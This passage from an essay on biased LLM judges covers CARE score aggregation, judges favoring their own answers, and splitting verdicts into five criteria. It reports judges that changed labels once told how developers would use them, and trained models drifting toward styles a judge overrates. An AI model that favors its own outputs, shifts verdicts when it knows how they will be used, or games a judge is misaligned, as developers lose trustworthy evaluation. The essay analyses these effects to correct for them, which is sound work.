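In Kohli's tests, the standard vote-weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove the shared error itself, which is possible when judges have the same bias to different degrees. Suppose one judge adds 2 points to long answers and another adds 1. Doubling the second judge's score and subtracting the first judge's cancels the bonus and leaves the quality, though it also magnifies the noise. If both judges added the same amount, no such combination would work.

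CARE does not require knowing the bias in advance. It uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as biases. It then combines the scores, weighting each judge by how its scores relate to the quality factor.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets in which judges gave scores, and its error was on average 17 percent lower than that of a simple average of the judges. The largest reduction in error they reported, 26.8 percent, was relative to a majority vote on one dataset. Relative to a simple average on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9 percent.

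One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six datasets with yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts. But a developer would have to pick the right version. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 69.5 percent of the time and the other 54.3 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for a simple average.

CARE can also treat a bias as quality, as it would with length if every judge responded more strongly to length than to quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where this might happen.

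Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining correlated votes, but did not test this. The figure of 2.2 judges is for a simple vote, and CARE may do better when some judges have more of a shared bias than others.

### Splitting one judgment into five

Yang and colleagues found that a judge's capability was a poor guide to its fairness, so choosing a capable judge may not avoid self-preference. They gave each of their 20 models 100 pairs of answers with a clear difference in quality, and 13 models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time. When the answers were about equally good, six of those 13 favored their own by more than 8 percentage points, four favored other models' by more than 8, and three fell in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of all 20 at recognizing the better answer and also had the largest self-preference.

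The study calls the six models "Machiavellian judges". The name suggests that they act strategically, but the experiment did not test whether they were pursuing any goal.

Yang and colleagues then had four models with high self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of the five criteria won overall. The researchers reasoned that a general liking for an answer would have less influence on narrow questions. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average, and the models recognized clearly better answers about as well as before. LongCat's self-preference fell by 70 percent, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20 percent.

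It is unclear how much of this improvement came from splitting the judgment. The study describes the original method in one place as a single choice between two answers, and in another as separate scores on the same five qualities. If the second description is correct, the improvement would come from comparing the answers directly.

Splitting the judgment would do little about a manager protecting a bonus, who could favor the same project on all five questions.

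### Whether a manager or an AI judge is easier to allow for

A director can often predict the direction of a manager's bias without measuring it. The payroll manager gains from good news about any project they run, so the director can expect optimism about the next one. An AI judge's bias on one task is a weaker guide to its bias on another. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, favored its own wrong answers on factual questions but not on mathematics. Yang and colleagues also report that self-preference varies with the task, but their figures conflict. For Gemma-3-27B on text generation, they list a bias of −12 points in one table and +12 in another.

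A manager's bias is harder to correct by the right amount than an AI judge's, because the manager can respond to the correction. A judge with fixed parameters cannot respond to a correction made after its verdict. A developer can also test the judge on 100 items of known quality as often as necessary, while a manager would soon notice such a test. A correction based on these tests should hold until the model, the prompt or the kind of work changes. Morandi considers such changes the main reason corrections fail in practice.

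An AI judge might still react to a correction if its prompt mentions it. The Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment changed their labels when the prompt described how developers would use the labels, so a developer should keep any planned adjustment out of the prompt.

Correcting for the bias is harder when the corrected scores are used to train another model. The judge stays the same, but training changes the other model in whatever way earns higher scores, which may include adopting a style that the judge overrates and the correction misses. The developer then has the same problem as the director, because the correction has changed the behavior it was based on.

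An AI judge's bias is easier to correct for than a manager's when the task is repeated and some trusted answers are available. On a new task with no trusted answers, the manager's bias is easier to correct for, because knowing what the manager stands to gain at least suggests to the director which way the report is wrong.
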